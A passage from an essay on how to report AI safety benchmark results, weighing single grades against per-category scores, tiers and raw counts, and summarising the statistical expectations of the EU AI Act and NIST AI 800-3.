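The best argument for a single grade is that buyers have to choose a model. A hospital that needs a chatbot by next month can't wait for 1,600 prompts per category, and if it is given twelve scores with intervals, it may base its choice on whichever category it happens to notice. A grade based on all the prompts has the smallest sampling error of any score the benchmark can offer. It also cuts the 540 comparisons to 45 and makes it harder for a developer to advertise only its best category.

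Choosing a model also takes less evidence than publishing a ranking. In the fraud example, the difference between A and B is far from significant. But if every split of their disagreements was equally likely beforehand, A has an 81% chance of being the safer model. A buyer who must pick one should pick A if price and usefulness are equal. A 5% error rate makes sense for a public claim that A is safer, but not for a choice the buyer has to make anyway.

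A single grade can hide what a buyer needs to know. Suppose one model fails 5% of prompts in each of twelve equal categories, and another fails 60% of self-harm prompts and none of the others. Both have an overall unsafe rate of 5% and would get the same grade, but the second would be a bad choice for a service used by teenagers. The grade also depends on weights that the buyer didn't choose.

Separate category scores would reveal the self-harm problem, but readers may then rank models on differences of a point or two. Tiers discourage that but hide how large the differences are. A model's tier can also depend on which other models are in the table, because adding models makes the correction for multiple comparisons stricter. Raw counts preserve the most information of the three. Readers can compute a confidence interval from "3 of 100", but they can't run a paired test.

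I would publish all the labels and show tiers for each category with the counts beside them. I would give an overall grade only with its weights and a warning for any category where a model does much worse than its overall grade. That warning is also a statistical claim, so it needs enough prompts to support it.

### What official texts ask for

Khan and Hadfield-Menell observe that risk assessments under the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework increasingly draw on benchmark results. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify a number of prompts, a confidence level or a rule for comparing models. Developers can rely on codes of practice to demonstrate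 compliance until harmonized standards are available, so any more precise statistical requirement would have to come from those codes or standards.

NIST AI 800-3 is more explicit about statistics, but it offers methods and doesn't set a pass mark. In its announcement, NIST says there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" for measuring performance and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. NIST asks evaluators to define the kind of accuracy they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. An evaluator could follow that advice and still publish a ranking in which no two neighboring models are clearly different, as long as they stated the uncertainty plainly.
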